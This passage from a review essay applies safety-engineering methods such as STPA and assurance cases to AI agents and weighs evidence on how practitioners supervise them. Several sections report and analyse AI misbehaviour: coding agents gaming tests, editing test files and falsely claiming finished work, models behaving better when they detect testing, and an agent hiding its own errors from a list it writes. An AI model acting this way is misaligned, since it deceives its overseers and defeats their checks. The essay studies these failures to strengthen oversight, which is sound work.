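System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, starts from the losses people want to avoid and examines who controls what, and with what information. NASA and the aviation and nuclear industries have applied it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a loss can happen even when every component works properly.

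For the returns agent, the loss is money paid to people who are not owed it. The team draws the control structure: a manager sets the policy, the agent orders refunds from the payment system, and the clerk can cancel them. The clerk's feedback is the morning list. The team then considers how each control action could be unsafe. Cancellation, for example, is unsafe if the clerk:

- does not cancel a wrong refund,
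- cancels a correct one, or
- cancels after the money has gone.

(Engineers also consider actions that stop too soon or last too long, which does not apply to a single click.)

The last step is to work out how each unsafe action could happen. For example, the payment system sends refunds at midnight, but the clerk gets the list at nine the next morning, too late to cancel any of them. The agent, the payment system and the clerk may all be doing what the shop designed them to do. The shop could fix this by sending the list before closing time or holding payments until noon.

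An FMEA team could also find the problem if it listed "cancel a refund in time" as one of the clerk's tasks. The team could easily overlook this task, though, because the table above covers only the agent, and every row in it could be perfect even if the clerk couldn't cancel a refund in time.

Analysts using STPA also examine where feedback comes from. If the agent writes the morning list, the clerk cannot see a refund that the agent left off, whether by mistake or to hide it. The shop can fix this by having the payment system write the list, without having to determine the agent's motives.

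### What AI teams thought of the two methods

In interviews between June and August 2022, Rismani and colleagues introduced both methods to 30 people who assessed the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. Participants welcomed the structure because their existing reviews relied on brainstorming and differed from product to product. They found FMEA more familiar but thought it neglected how people use a system. STPA covered that better but required cooperation between teams with different priorities.

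Many interviewees doubted that their companies would adopt either method. Product teams earned credit for launches, and some could choose whether to have an ethics review. Reviewers did not always have the power to act on what they found. A product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would have to hire a new type of person.

Other objections concerned the technology. It was hard to get anyone to write down a model of the entire system, and a general-purpose language model has no single use to analyse. One researcher said people might not know whether a harm was 10% or 90% likely, which makes a likelihood score little more than a guess.

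Participants gave only first impressions of each method, after a five-minute explanation and about ten minutes of discussion. The example was a car tyre for one method and a surgical technique for the other. The interviews are good evidence of what would hinder adoption, but nobody analysed a real system, so they cannot show that either method finds failures that AI teams would otherwise miss.

### How engineers come to trust an assurance case

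Once engineers have found and dealt with the hazards, they may have to convince someone else that the system is safe enough, which they can do with an assurance case. A safety case is one kind of assurance case, and others cover qualities such as security. Standards and regulations call for assurance cases in industries including rail signalling, nuclear power and defence.

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. The most common ways to gain confidence were review by colleagues, comparison with checklists and the use of "defeaters", which are explicit reasons to doubt the argument. Suppose the returns shop claims that a person can stop any wrong refund and offers the clerk's daily list as evidence. A reviewer could raise the defeater that the clerk gets the list after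 the refunds are paid. The shop would then have to change the timing or withdraw the claim.

Participants preferred these methods to ones that calculate confidence as a number. This was reasonable, because the number can depend on how the argument is divided. If an engineer is 95% sure of each step and multiplies the figures together, splitting an argument into two steps gives 90% confidence, while splitting it into ten gives 60%, although the evidence is the same. More sophisticated methods are designed to avoid such effects, but when Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce published examples of several, they mostly failed or found the results implausible.

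A weakness of review by colleagues is that people who share an assumption will not list it as a reason for doubt. Diemert et al. recruited participants through their professional networks. They studied how practitioners gain confidence but did not measure how often that confidence was justified.

### Safety cases for advanced AI

AI developers and governments have begun to adopt safety cases, but Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, argue that traditional safety cases suit modern AI poorly. Designers of a rail signal specify how each part should behave, and the signal then stays largely the same until the next approved change, but developers of a large model discover much of what it can do only after training. The supplier may also change the model after the deployer has finished the safety case.

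Often there are no agreed right answers to test against either, so the argument becomes that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. Lee and colleagues accept this argument as legitimate and provide a template for it, but note that nobody may ever have certified those people or that software. A hospital could show that an AI tool misses no more cases than its doctors do and still not know whether either rate is acceptable.

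Reviewers can challenge these safety cases much as they challenge the older ones. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro raised doubts that Diemert's participants would call defeaters, such as whether the case covered the model's tools.

Deception could undermine test evidence in a way that rail engineers do not have to consider, because a signal behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is present. If a model could recognise a test and behave better during it, good results, however many, would show only how it behaves when tested. Developers would then need other evidence, such as findings from examining the model's internal workings or a demonstration that their controls hold even if the model misbehaves.

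### Models that game tests or deceive people

The basic worry is that training rewards what the developer can measure, which never exactly matches what the developer intends. A model that happens on a shortcut to a high score gets the same reward as one that does the task properly, so training strengthens the shortcut even if the model is not malicious. Amodei and colleagues illustrated this early on with a cleaning robot that hides dirt instead of removing it.

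A model may go further and learn to deceive if false reports earn more approval than admissions of failure. In the more serious case, it acquires a goal its developers did not intend and can predict that they would retrain it or switch it off if it misbehaved openly. It would then have a reason to behave well until misbehaving could succeed.

Researchers have plenty of evidence of the simpler problem. Coding agents have hardcoded answers, edited test files and claimed full reviews of files they never opened. Users have also caught false claims outside experiments, during real work, though some may have been honest mistakes.

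This evidence does not show that more capable models cheat more. In Zhao and colleagues' programming tasks, weaker models had larger gaps between visible and hidden test results, though a lack of skill may explain that. More capable models might cheat in ways that this gap does not reveal, but then a small gap would not be evidence for or against the claim that they cheat more.

The experiments with coding agents show that some agents will break the rules to complete an assignment, but not that any of them is hiding a long-term goal or waiting for an opportunity to act against its developers.

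### Why practitioners may not mention deception

Gao and colleagues list eight concerns, and none is that a model might deceive its overseers. Perhaps deception is too rare in these developers' work to mention. This is almost certainly true of much of the software that practitioners have described. A credit scorecard only adds up points, so it cannot deceive its overseers, and most systems in use in 2020 were closer to a scorecard than to an agent. This explanation is weaker for coding agents, which have gamed tests in experiments and made false claims to their users.

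Even a rare failure can deserve attention if it is severe and hard to detect. Suppose the returns shop adds deliberate deception to its FMEA table, with 10 for severity and 10 for difficulty of detection. Nobody at the shop can estimate how likely deception is, but a likelihood score of 1 gives a priority of 100, below the outdated refund policy, while a score of 2 gives 200, the highest in the table.

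Another explanation is that the studies did not look for concerns about deceptive models. Gao and colleagues asked about "AI safety" in general, but when participants raised subjects such as superintelligence replacing humans, the interviewers steered them back to concrete technical failures. This was a reasonable way to keep to the subject, but it makes participants' silence about deceptive models less informative. The survey and the incident analysis used headings taken from the interviews, so neither could reveal a concern that the interviews had missed. Siva Kumar and colleagues expressly limited their study to malicious attackers and did not investigate reward hacking. Neither study can therefore show that practitioners considered deceptive models and dismissed them.

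Alternatively, deception may be occurring that practitioners cannot detect. A false report that deceives its reader looks like a true one, and if the error surfaces later, staff may record it as unreliable output, the largest category of incident. Users of coding agents caught many false claims because they could run the program and see that it still failed. A clinician reading an AI-written summary of a long medical history has no similarly quick way to check it.

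The absence of reports of deception is stronger evidence against it when people were more likely to notice and report it. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent sometimes deceives its users. If staff would notice and report it 80% of the time, the absence of reports should lower the estimate to about 5%. If they would do so only 5% of the time, the estimate should fall to just over 19%. The absence of reports doesn't make deception more likely in either case, so researchers who think it is common need other evidence.

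Deployers can get some of that evidence by comparing what an agent reports with records that it cannot alter. The comparison also finds honest mistakes, so it is worth doing whichever explanation is right. But it works much better for common problems than for rare ones. If an agent misbehaves in 2% of runs, a check of 200 random runs will find about four cases. If it misbehaves in one run out of 10,000, the same check has a 2% chance of finding any. Permission limits help more with rare problems, because they do not depend on anyone noticing the misbehavior.

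### Planning for stronger systems

Alignment researchers can also answer that they are preparing for models that are more capable than the systems discussed in these interviews, act for longer and have more information about how people test them. It would then be unsurprising that a developer adapting a language model in 2024 had never encountered the problem.

This reply does show that the interviews cannot refute the worry. Safety engineers make the same kind of argument. Dam designers plan for floods larger than any on record, and they don't treat the absence of such a flood as a reason to build a lower wall. Waiting for cases is also riskier when the technology moves quickly. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, so there may be little time between the first clear incident and a much stronger system.

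But the dam's designers have rainfall records and a tested theory of how water behaves. Alignment researchers have experiments on current models and arguments about how training might shape later ones, so they should be less certain how likely severe deception is. The reply also does not show that a safeguard designed for a future model will work in a busy hospital, or that deployers should neglect the failures they already have. And a prediction cannot be tested if its supporters can always say it is about the next system. They can avoid this by stating in advance what they expect a particular generation of models to do and which result would change their minds.

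Deployers can prepare for stronger models without predicting when they will arrive. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to advanced AI and proposes a constraint any deployer could adopt: safeguards must always match the model's actual capabilities and freedom to act. If the safeguards are no longer sufficient, the people running the system must detect this and either strengthen them or restrict what the model may do.

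For the returns shop, that would mean limiting a newly upgraded agent to small refunds until staff had repeated their tests. Detecting the mismatch is harder, because a shop that tests only whether refunds are correct would not learn that the new version had also become better at recognising a test. The supplier is more likely to know, and would need to tell the shop before the upgrade reached the shop's customers.

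## How far practitioners' accounts can be trusted

People who supervise AI know things about their work that an outsider would struggle to guess, such as which warnings everyone ignores. They can also forget, flatter themselves or misjudge what a tool does for them, so how far to trust their accounts depends on what the researcher asked.

### What 18 interviews can establish

One credible account is enough to show that a practice exists. For example, a developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that he had shipped a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. An interviewer can also ask how he checked the code and why he thought those checks were enough, which a usage log would not record.

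A small set of interviews will usually reveal a common practice. If one practitioner in ten does something and would mention it, 18 randomly chosen interviewees will include at least one such person 85% of the time. For a practice that one in fifty follows, the chance is about 30%. Salerno and colleagues stopped at 18 interviews because the last two had produced no new themes. More interviews with similar people would probably have added little, but people outside the researchers' network might have described something else.

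Small samples give poor estimates of how common a practice is. If nine of 18 randomly chosen people skip a check, the true share could be anywhere from 26% to 74%. Most of these samples were also purposive (researchers chose people for their experience or to get a variety of roles), so even that range understates the uncertainty.

A study's findings can depend more on which people it includes than on which tasks it covers. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents about how much autonomy they gave the agent in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, while differences between kinds of work explained 2.1%. Replacing a few participants in a study of 17 people could therefore change its findings considerably.

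The form of the question can also affect how well practitioners say they understand their agents. Almost half of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described partial or no understanding of what their agent did, while 73% of respondents to the follow-up survey said they understood it fully. Differences between the two groups may explain part of this gap, but an interviewer's follow-up questions probably also exposed gaps in understanding that a tick box would not.

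No number of interviews would show whether a check prevents harm, because people cannot describe the errors they missed.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial by the nonprofit evaluator METR, compared developers' beliefs with measurements. The researchers recruited 16 developers, partly through professional networks, who completed 246 real tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use it. They reported their own working times, and the researchers checked a subset against screen recordings.

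The developers expected AI to cut the time they spent on tasks by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

They could still predict fairly well which tasks would take longer, with correlations between forecast and actual time of 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it, where 1 would be perfect. They were wrong about how each task compared with the same task done the other way, which they never saw. Judging whether human review catches errors requires a similar comparison. An investment manager who told McGee that the human override catches bad trades was judging what would have happened without it, so his claim deserves less trust than a safety driver's report of losing points on a licence.

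The slowdown finding may be out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

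Both later results are compatible with no effect, and METR considers them unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. The missing people and tasks were probably those that AI helped most, so the true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers also ran several agents at once and could not say how long each task had taken.

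Other evidence from 2026 also suggests a speed-up, though its size is uncertain. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. They reported a median speed-up of three times but a median gain of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, perhaps because AI makes it easy to do tasks of little value. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains.

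Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from records rather than practitioners' accounts. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Kwa calculates that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Kwa assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the calculation.

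Safety evaluations have also relied on practitioners' accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company judged the model's abilities mainly from a survey of 16 staff, because the model had scored too high on most of the relevant tests for them to be informative. METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion, but based on other evidence.

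Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts an estimate that an Anthropic model had quadrupled staff productivity. Its author thinks well-informed employees would say the model made them about 1.5 times as productive, but considers careful surveys among the best ways to measure the effect. Using surveys is reasonable when nobody can run a clean trial, provided the developer doesn't base a safety argument on them alone.

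### What developers report and what they do

Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, fits much of what developers tell interviewers. New users let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that, with experience, people intervene when something goes wrong instead of approving every step. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69% of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents, and a third said they had become less careful with permission requests over time.

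An interruption is not always oversight, though. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. The comparison also doesn't follow the same people over time. Users who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent from the start, or may give it harder work.

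The clearest conflict concerns permission requests, in which an agent asks to run a command or open a file. Salerno and colleagues found that 48% of their respondents said they read these requests carefully, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. Users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans. This fits the interviews, in which developers described planning as a large part of supervision.

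An approval rate of 97% does not prove carelessness, because someone who read every command and judged it correctly would also approve 97% if that share were harmless. The pulmonary embolism records were ambiguous in the same way, because they contained no independently determined correct answer.

In a test for Anthropic, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work in a specially built coding environment and replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

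The testers may have been careless because they had no code of their own to lose, but knowing that somebody was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Anthropic used the result to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so it stood to gain from a low human score. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss most of them.

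Some people may also break their own rules without knowing it. Sixty-two percent of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. But many Claude Code users have saved a rule that lets the agent run any Python program without asking, and such a program can open any file the user can.

Practitioners can also work more carefully than their accounts suggest. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed code. People had written all of it, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Twenty participants said they had judged both kinds by the same criteria, but on average reviewers looked at the code labelled as AI-generated for longer, by up to 60% where it was complex. The participants' accounts may still have been accurate, since someone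 can apply the same criteria more slowly. The researchers planted faults but did not count how many each person found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

### Which way the distortions push

Researchers who recruit through professional networks tend to reach skilled and interested people. This probably makes supervision look more competent, and AI more useful, than they usually are. It could also exaggerate how often people let agents run unchecked, because enthusiasts may trust agents more.

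Open recruitment also brings in unreliable responses. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and kept 203. They removed 251 for finishing too fast and 43 as duplicates. Five submissions contained text identifying the respondent as a bot or language model, and another included an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". Language models are likely to describe textbook practice, so any of their responses left in the sample probably make developers look more conscientious than they are.

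Confidentiality agreements discourage practitioners from discussing failures. They made developers outside Microsoft hesitate to talk to Dhanorkar and colleagues. Interview studies are therefore likely to miss serious incidents and unusual arrangements at secretive firms, and incidents will look rarer than they are.

When an employer studies its own staff, they may tell it what it wants to hear. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them about using Claude. The answers were not anonymous, and the company warned that staff might have exaggerated the benefits. It also analysed 200,000 session transcripts, which supported their account of delegating more. Between February and August 2025, Claude's average longest run of actions without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2. But the transcripts could not confirm the 50% productivity gain that staff reported.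 In the test with the dangerous command, Anthropic instead had an interest in making human reviewers look bad.

People are also reluctant to tell an interviewer that they skip checks, especially if they could lose their job for it, so an admission is stronger evidence than a denial. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of respondents admitted that they often approved at least one type of action without close review, and the true share is probably higher.

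A truthful answer can also mislead. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's *code*, 61% often approved some of its *actions* without close review, only slightly below the 67% among other developers. An interviewer who asked only about code could therefore overestimate how closely these developers supervised their agents. Expressions of concern are no more reliable. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions this way.

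### Which findings have aged

Dhanorkar and colleagues finished their interviews in August 2025, and Pan and colleagues finished theirs that November. Agents have since taken on much longer tasks. Salerno and colleagues' interviews, from June to August 2026, and Wu and colleagues' survey, from August and September 2026, allow a partial check of whether the earlier accounts still hold.

Several of the older complaints are still common. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 37% of respondents often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused, and 41% said agents often reported work as finished when parts were missing or broken. Another question found that 59% considered it very or extremely demanding to understand code they had not written. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said of a three-hour deadline, "I'm not going to read anything."

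Developers may be watching agents more than they used to. In 2025 they seldom did, perhaps because runs were so short. In 2026, 57% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The difference could be due to longer runs, a different sample, or respondents' wish to sound diligent.

| Finding | What it mostly depends on | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
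| AI slows down experienced developers | Weak models | Probably no longer true |
| Most agents run for ten steps or fewer | Weak models, and a wish for control | Limits have loosened, at least for coding agents |
| Developers restart confused sessions | Weak models | Still common |
| Developers skim or skip review before a deadline | Time | Still reported |
| Screeners agree with a risk score to avoid trouble | Authority | A better score would not remove the pressure |
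| Nobody looks after a hospital's model once it is in use | Authority and staffing | A better model would still need an owner |
| Safety drivers lose licence points for the car's mistakes | Liability | Depends on the law |

Better models can make the problem of time worse. Someone who reads every change finds a fault about once in ten changes if 10% are faulty, but must read about 199 sound changes for each fault if only one in 200 is faulty. Under a deadline, skipping the next change then looks sensible. The findings about time, authority and liability are therefore likely to stay relevant longer than those about what a 2025 agent could do, although new laws or staffing could change them too.

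A product update can also make a finding out of date. On 14 August 2026, during the fieldwork for both 2026 studies, Anthropic began making the automatic check the default in new Claude Code sessions on several plans. Users on those plans who are interviewed next year about permission requests may rarely see them.

### Combining interviews, records and planted errors

Each method makes up for a weakness in the others. Interviews supply reasons, usage records show what people did, and a planted error has a known answer. A study of developers could combine them like this:

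1. Ask each developer how they check an agent's work, half in person and half through an anonymous form, to see how much the interviewer's presence changes the answers.
2. Record for several weeks what they open, approve, reject and interrupt.
3. Replace the text of about one permission request in 100 with a dangerous one, as Anthropic did, so that approving it does nothing. Add some that look alarming but are harmless, to count needless rejections.
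4. Show each developer a few of their own decisions and ask what they were thinking.

The researchers could then test whether people who say they read carefully catch more errors. To measure a detection rate of around 20% to within five percentage points, they would need about 246 planted requests. If one request in 100 were planted and each developer handled 100 requests a day, 25 developers would see about that many in ten working days. In practice the study would need more people, because one careless developer would account for ten of the results. Dangerous commands are easier to recognise than subtle bugs, so the researchers should plant both and report the results for each separately.

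Participants should agree beforehand that planted errors may appear, but should not be told when. Their employer should never see individual results, because people who fear punishment, as some Chinese safety drivers had reason to, will either refuse to take part or behave unnaturally.

In a hospital, a false result planted in a real patient's record could lead to the wrong treatment even if the researchers planned to remove it, and a doctor who spends time on an invented problem has less time for real patients. In a bank, a planted fraud alert could freeze a real customer's card. Researchers can use past cases, simulated patients or a copy of the payment system instead. These tests are less realistic, because staff who know that nobody is waiting for treatment or money may be less careful or have more time to think.

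Real failures can fill part of that gap. A software fault showed Allegheny's screeners wrong scores about real families, which would have been hard to justify as an experiment. Researchers then used the records to study how staff responded. Other deployers could make such studies possible by keeping a record of what the system displayed at each decision and the data needed to work out what it should have displayed.
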